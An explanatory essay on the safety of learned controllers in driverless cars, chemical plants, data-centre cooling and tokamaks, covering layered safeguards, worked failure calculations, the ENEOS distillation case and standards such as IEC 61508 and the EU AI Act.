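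The public can't tell which of these is closest because the regulator keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Even a two-thirds reduction would be disappointing for a fix that was supposed to solve the problem. Some of the later incidents may also be unrelated to the original fault, as on 12 January.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, guidance that extends the two older automotive safety standards to systems that use artificial intelligence. It covers how developers choose training data, test a model, and monitor it on the road. Developers should write an assurance argument, a structured case for why the system is safe enough, and review it when the software or its surroundings change.

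In the school-bus case, the developer changed one part of the software, but the harm came from another. A developer who reviewed the safety argument after each release would have had to ask whether cars still stayed stopped for a school bus, and could have tested this with recorded encounters before August. However, ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary and doesn't set an acceptable error rate or a number of test miles. A developer who follows it must explain why a correction should work, but only experience on the road can confirm that it does.

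Waymo has had a similar experience on freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June 2026 because some had driven into closed construction zones. Waymo had stopped its freeway service in May. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving nine days later, according to the recall filing (NHTSA, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

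On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). A ban like this removes the hazard at once, while a software fix has to wait until someone finds the cause.

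Taking driverless cars off freeways may reduce safety as well as convenience. If the cars really have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, passengers who now make the same trips with human drivers are in more danger. But Waymo has carried passengers on freeways only since 2025, so most of its record comes from slower streets. A car that drives into a construction zone at 65 mph covers 29 m every second, which gives workers there very little time to get out of the way.

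## What follows for learning-based control of industrial plants?

A chemical plant keeps most people at a distance, whereas a driverless car has to avoid people who may step in front of it at any moment. Engineers also usually surround a dangerous process in a plant with several safeguards that involve no learning. A learned controller can therefore make mistakes there without hurting anyone, as long as it leaves those safeguards enough time to act.

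### From the control loop to the relief valve

*Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020) gives the example of a vessel that normally runs at 3 bar and has a limit of 5 bar. If its control valve sticks open, the vessel could rupture and cause a major fire. The safeguards act one after another as the pressure rises. The failure rates and pressures below are Goteti's, and the times are typical values.

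| Safeguard | Acts at | Time it needs | Fails when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control loop | 3 bar | About a second | 1 time in 10 |
| Alarm and operator | 3.5 bar | Ten minutes | 1 in 10, or at least 1 in 2 under stress |
| Automatic trip | 3.75 bar | Ten seconds | 1 in 100 |
| Relief valve | 4 bar | Under a second | 1 in 100 |

The operator acts second but is by far the slowest. If the pressure rises by 0.025 bar a minute, ten minutes pass between the alarm and the trip. At 0.25 bar a minute, only one minute passes. That is too little time for the operator to respond, but the trip can still work before the relief valve opens.

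The failure rates of these safeguards can be multiplied together only if the safeguards fail independently. In Goteti's calculation, the control loop fails once in ten years, and the trip and the relief valve each fail once in 100 demands. The vessel then ruptures 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years, which is just within the example's limit for an accident that kills one person. The calculation leaves out the operator, which seems right because the alarm comes from the same pressure controller whose failure starts the accident. The relief valve is the most independent of the four, since a typical one has a spring and no software.

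### Advice, set points and valves

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, describes three ways to use AI in a plant. The AI can suggest target values to an operator, set the targets of the ordinary control loops itself, or move the valves directly.

Bad advice has no direct effect on the plant until somebody follows it, so the operator remains a safeguard. But checking advice takes time. If an operator has ten minutes to answer an alarm and spends three checking a plausible but wrong suggestion, only seven are left.

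If the AI sets targets, the ordinary loops still correct small disturbances every second, and engineers can limit which targets the loops accept. The danger is that a new target can move the plant closer to its alarms. The slowly filling tank had 12 m³ of room and overflowed in ten minutes. If a learned controller keeps the tank fuller and leaves only 6 m³, the tank overflows in five.

A controller that moves valves directly has no ordinary control loop beneath it to correct a mistake. If it opens the tank's inlet fully, the flow rises tenfold and the remaining 6 m³ fills in 30 seconds. Its error rate also matters more. If a learned controller made a dangerous mistake once a year instead of once every ten years, Goteti's vessel would rupture once every 10,000 years, ten times as often as the limit allows, even if the trip and the relief valve worked as well as before.

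Language models usually run much further from the valves. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, places them mainly in business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Smaller predictive models are more common near the equipment, where some local controllers already use them to detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state.

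### A reactor closer to its limit

Suppose a reactor runs at 180 °C and trips at 200 °C. If its cooling fails at 180 °C, the temperature rises by 0.5 °C a minute, and this rate doubles with every 10 °C because the reaction speeds up. A learned controller discovers that a hotter reactor gives a better yield and raises the target. The alarm has to move up too, or it would sound all day, so engineers keep it 2 °C above the target. The time from an alarm at temperature T to the trip is

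28.9 × (2^(−(T − 180)/10) − 0.25) minutes.

| Target | Alarm | Rate of rise at the alarm | Time from alarm to trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 °C | 182 °C | 0.6 °C a minute | 17.9 minutes |
| 185 °C | 187 °C | 0.8 °C a minute | 10.5 minutes |
| 190 °C | 192 °C | 1.1 °C a minute | 5.3 minutes |
| 197 °C | 199 °C | 1.9 °C a minute | 31 seconds |

At 197 °C the operator has almost no time, because the temperature has less far to rise and rises more than three times as fast. But if the vessel can stand 220 °C, the safety system has about 5.4 minutes after the trip point, whatever the target was.

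The plant is still more dangerous than before. If the cooling fails once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the trip fails once in 100 demands, an accident happens once in 10,000 years with the operator and once in 1,000 years without. Ordinary fluctuations are also more likely to reach the trip point when it is only 3 °C above the target, and every needless trip leads to a restart, which has its own dangers.

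The controller's results would show none of this, only a better yield and no accidents for years. A fixed limit on the target temperature, set in a part of the system the learned controller can't change, would prevent the problem. With a limit of 185 °C, the operator keeps the usual ten minutes, and the plant loses the extra yield from the last 12 degrees.

### Four years on a distillation column

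The best-documented case of a learned controller moving valves in a chemical plant is in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. The liquid in the distillation column has to stay at the right level while the column uses as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation couldn't do both, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored.

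Engineers trained the controller by reinforcement learning on a simulator of the plant. They then checked its decisions against past operating data, including how it would have responded to earlier problems. For six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the controller moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe operation) still active. Operators could switch it off and return to the ordinary control system.

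The AI first ran alone for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. ENEOS reports that nobody had to take over and that every product met its specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff recall that operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They had time to call because the column needs an adjustment every 15 minutes. In a faster process, an operator who can't tell whether an unfamiliar move is a mistake may decide too late.

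Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of tests. It had worked through seasonal changes in outdoor temperature of about 40 °C and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. According to ENEOS, by 2026 it had been running for more than four years without problems related to the model. These are the companies' own figures, and the steam saving is relative to people adjusting valves by hand, so a better conventional controller might have achieved some of it.

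The 2023 announcement also says that the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's later account says that a new version of the model started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the new version weakens the claim that the controller adapts to a changed plant.

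Four good years are encouraging but too few to show how often rare mistakes happen. By the calculation used for driverless miles, a controller that has made no dangerous mistake in four years could still make up to 0.75 a year, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it makes fewer than one every ten years, as Goteti's calculation assumes for an ordinary loop, would take 30 years without one on a single column. ENEOS doesn't depend on such proof because, as its manager Yoshiro Sakura explained, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

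### Cooling with ordinary rules in reserve

Google's data centres went through similar stages. An AI system first recommended cooling settings to operators, who decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports cooling energy savings of around 40 per cent at that stage. By August 2018, Google was letting the system apply its settings directly in several data centres.

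*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud receive readings from thousands of sensors and predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions whose effects it can't predict confidently and checks the rest against limits set by operators. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.

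The local check is important because the AI may not correct a bad command for another five minutes. If the AI breaks a safety limit, control passes smoothly to a neutral state, and the site's ordinary rules can then run the cooling. Operators can also take over whenever they want. This kind of fallback suits cooling well because those rules kept the servers cool before the AI was introduced and only used more electricity.

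The direct system saved about 30 per cent after nine months, up from 12 per cent at launch but less than the advisory system's 40 per cent. The two systems' figures may not use the same baseline, but Gamble and Gao say they deliberately kept the AI within a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result.

DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane later tried a related system on the chilled-water plants of a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, they alternated daily between the AI and Trane's conventional controller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that the AI cut energy use by 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other.

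Every five minutes, the controller chooses values for 12 settings by comparing about 100,000 combinations. A program can guarantee that it obeys the 59 limits on the settings themselves. Another 24 limits apply to later measurements, such as a water temperature, and the controller relies on its own predictions to meet them. It adds a margin based on how much its neural networks disagree. Suppose the water must stay below 8.4 °C, and the networks predict 8.0 °C on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. With a margin of one standard deviation, the controller treats the prediction as 8.5 °C and rejects the action.

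The margin helps only if the networks disagree when they are wrong. In the trials, the AI stayed within most of the measured limits about as often as the conventional controller did, and both broke some limits that engineers had set too tightly. This level of compliance is acceptable for cooling a building, where a small violation does little harm, but not for running a reactor.

It isn't settled whether Google's original system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes only the two building trials and leaves out the original system because no public primary source establishes that it used reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, many of whom work at DeepMind or Google, describe their own algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

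### Plasma control in microseconds

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds extremely hot gas, called plasma, in a magnetic field so that atomic nuclei can fuse. Instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds. A 1 mm displacement that grows by a factor of 2.7 every 2 milliseconds reaches 10 cm in about 9 milliseconds, long before anyone could respond.

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller used on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Conventional controllers first calculate the shape of the plasma from magnetic measurements, which takes common programs 1 to 2 milliseconds. The learned controller instead uses a small neural network to turn the measurements directly into commands for 18 magnet coils every 250 microseconds. It can therefore issue about 37 commands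 while the displacement in the example grows to 10 cm.

A separate conventional loop, which runs every 50 microseconds, can keep the plasma from drifting up or down. The team left it on for the first test and switched it off partway through the next. The learned controller held the plasma just as well without it. The team ran their tests at the end of each plasma pulse, after other scientists had finished their experiments, so that a failure would spoil as little as possible.

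The team trained each controller in less than a day on a simulator. One of the first controllers then ran with stronger heating than in the pulse used to prepare its training. It kept the centre of the plasma in place, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Controllers trained later with a different treatment of plasma pressure kept errors in the overall shape within about 1.5 cm. A simulator can prepare a controller for a real machine, but the engineers learned only by running the machine which differences between the two mattered.

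Other groups are now working on the same problem. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) presents a control system for AI experiments on that machine, and *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports a demonstration on MAST Upgrade in Britain. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites 2026 work on the Chinese tokamaks EAST and EXL-50U, some of it still in simulation.

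These fusion machines are used for research. Losing control of the plasma ends the pulse and can damage the wall, but the machine contains so little fuel that the reaction stops by itself. Researchers can therefore test a learned controller on a process that is too fast for a person to supervise. A distillation column changes far more slowly, but it can hold tonnes of flammable liquid.

### What a slow plant can hide

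A slow process gives people time to act only if they know that something is wrong. Fouling, the build-up of scale and dirt on cooling surfaces, can go unnoticed because the controller compensates for it. Suppose a reactor needs 60 per cent of its clean cooling capacity, and fouling removes 2 percentage points a month. The controller opens the coolant valve a little further each month and keeps the temperature on target. After 20 months the valve is fully open and no spare capacity remains, so the next warm day or richer feed could start a runaway reaction. A temperature alarm would stay silent for those 20 months and then give operators only a few minutes to respond. An alarm on the valve's position could warn them a year earlier.

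Luo and colleagues encountered fouling and sensor drift in their cooling plants. Chillers lose capacity as they foul over months or years, then recover at once when cleaned. Temperature sensors drift, then jump back when a technician recalibrates them. The AI had learned to correct for some miscalibrated sensors, which helps until those sensors are recalibrated. If a sensor reads 1 °C low and the AI has learned to add a degree, its corrected reading will be 1 °C too high once the sensor is recalibrated. The team retrained the model daily, but a day adds only about 290 examples, while a month of earlier data contains about 10,000.

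Some harm is unavoidable by the time it first appears. Suppose operators feed a chemical into a reactor at 10 kg a minute, and it normally reacts at once. One day the reactor is too cold, so only half of it reacts. After half an hour, 150 kg of unreacted chemical has collected, and no thermometer measures it. If each kilogram would heat the mixture by 0.5 °C when it reacted, the 150 kg could heat it by 75 °C. Stopping the feed doesn't remove what is already inside. A learned controller that responds to the low temperature by adding more of the chemical increases the danger while its readings seem to improve.

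Measurements can also arrive too late. A pipe with 2 mm of metal to spare lasts ten years if corrosion removes 0.2 mm a year. If a learned controller finds a hotter, more efficient setting at which corrosion removes 1 mm a year, the pipe lasts two years. Inspections every four years would be too infrequent to catch this, and the controller's energy score would remain excellent until the pipe leaked.

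In each of these cases, harm comes long after the first wrong command, but most of that time passes before anyone has a sign of trouble. Engineers have to measure what the controller is using up, such as spare cooling, unreacted material or wall thickness. They also have to set limits on those quantities, because a reward based on yield or energy doesn't account for them.

### Learning by trial on a running plant

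In a simulator, a controller can try out bad actions without causing harm. On a live plant, a controller that makes a decision every five minutes, and makes one in 100 at random to learn from it, would run nearly three experiments a day. If one random action in 1,000 is dangerous, it would take a dangerous action about once a year.

Luo and colleagues let their controller experiment on the real cooling plants, within its limits, because they had no accurate simulator. They had less than a year of past data, from a conventional controller that followed fixed rules and never changed many of the settings. Neural networks trained on this data therefore learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's load alone. Their predictions fitted the old data well but were useless for choosing settings.

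The team found this by testing the model on cases with known answers, such as how energy use should change when a chiller's temperature target rises by half a degree Fahrenheit. The model's average error on past data was low and had not revealed the problem. Engineers who test a learned controller only on records from the controller it replaces could easily miss a similar problem.

Past data can also mislead a model about cause and effect, which is more dangerous. Operators open a cooling valve when a reactor gets hot, so open valves coincide with high temperatures in the records. A model that learns only this association may predict that opening the valve heats the reactor. The records also contain few accidents, because operators and trips prevented them, so the model has the least data about the conditions where a mistake would do the most harm.

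Simulators avoid experiments on the real plant but contain only the physics that somebody put in. CISA recommends testing AI first on separate equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and then on the live plant. For six months in Yokkaichi, operators typed in the settings the controller recommended. This added another useful step, because it tested the controller on the real column while a person could still reject each action. But it covered only the conditions that occurred in those six months and the actions that operators were willing to accept.

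### What the rules say about safety functions

CISA's voluntary guidance is the most direct about where AI should not be used. It warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industry, and that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and make sure that every AI-enabled process can go back to conventional automation or manual control.

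CISA's advice on human approval suits a column that needs an adjustment every 15 minutes, but people can't approve individual commands in a loop that runs every 250 microseconds. CISA also notes that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Fast equipment therefore has to return to conventional control automatically.

The process-safety standard also makes it hard to use a neural network in a trip. The edition that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted covers application software with fixed programs or limited programming languages, and refers developers who use more general languages to IEC 61508, the general standard. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels.

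ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function, AI that can only affect one indirectly, and AI kept separate so that it cannot affect one. It also classifies AI technology by whether existing safety standards are enough to check it, whether additional methods could close the gap, or whether no known method can. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in preparation and is meant to add requirements.

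The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of such systems must manage risks, test and document the system, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products, such as machinery, that have their own EU safety rules.

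The Act's categories only loosely match the physical danger. Synthetic rubber plants aren't on the infrastructure list, so a controller like the one in Yokkaichi would probably fall outside that category. Data centres may be on the list, but a controller that only saves energy, while a separate system protects the servers, is probably not a safety component.

### Should the safety layer learn too?

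Engineers who want to keep AI out of the safety layer can point to how simple a trip is. Goteti's trip compares one pressure with 3.75 bar and closes a valve. A technician can test the whole function by simulating a high reading and watching the valve. A neural network that judges danger from 50 measurements can't be tested this way because there are far too many combinations of readings, and every retraining changes the network.

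Evidence of a trip's reliability would come much too slowly from operation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a trip fails less than once in 100 demands, engineers need about 300 demands without a failure. If a real demand occurs once in ten years, that takes 3,000 years on one plant. Engineers could simulate 300 demands in an afternoon, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulator. If the same simulator also trained the controller, the trip might miss the conditions that the controller handles badly.

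The case for admitting AI is that it might detect hazards that fixed limits can't. No single reading reveals 150 kg of unreacted chemical, but a model that compares the feed with the heat released might. Engineers already trust people to make such judgements, and analysts assume they fail one time in ten, or at least one time in two under stress. A learned monitor could be less reliable than a trip and still improve on that.

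A learned monitor could also work alongside the fixed trip. Suppose a hazard arises once in ten years and the trip fails one time in 100, which gives an accident every 1,000 years. A monitor that caught four out of five of those failures would reduce this to one every 5,000 years. It would need its own valve, because if it shared one with the trip, a stuck valve would disable both.

False alarms could cancel the monitor's benefit, as they can with a more sensitive trip. At the same rate of one accident in 10,000 restarts, a monitor that prevents 0.0008 accidents a year but trips the plant needlessly once a month adds 0.0012. With one needless trip a year, it adds only 0.0001 and is well worth having. The monitor reduces accidents overall only if it causes fewer than eight needless trips a year, and a new monitor on a changing plant could easily cause more.

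The arguments against AI are strongest where it would replace a fixed trip or could delay one, and there they seem decisive for now. They are much weaker against an AI monitor that can only add a warning or a shutdown. For slow hazards, a warning may be enough. If the monitor detects that a reactor is losing its spare cooling capacity a year before its cooling valve is fully open, the operators can schedule a cleaning, and a false alarm leads only to an inspection.
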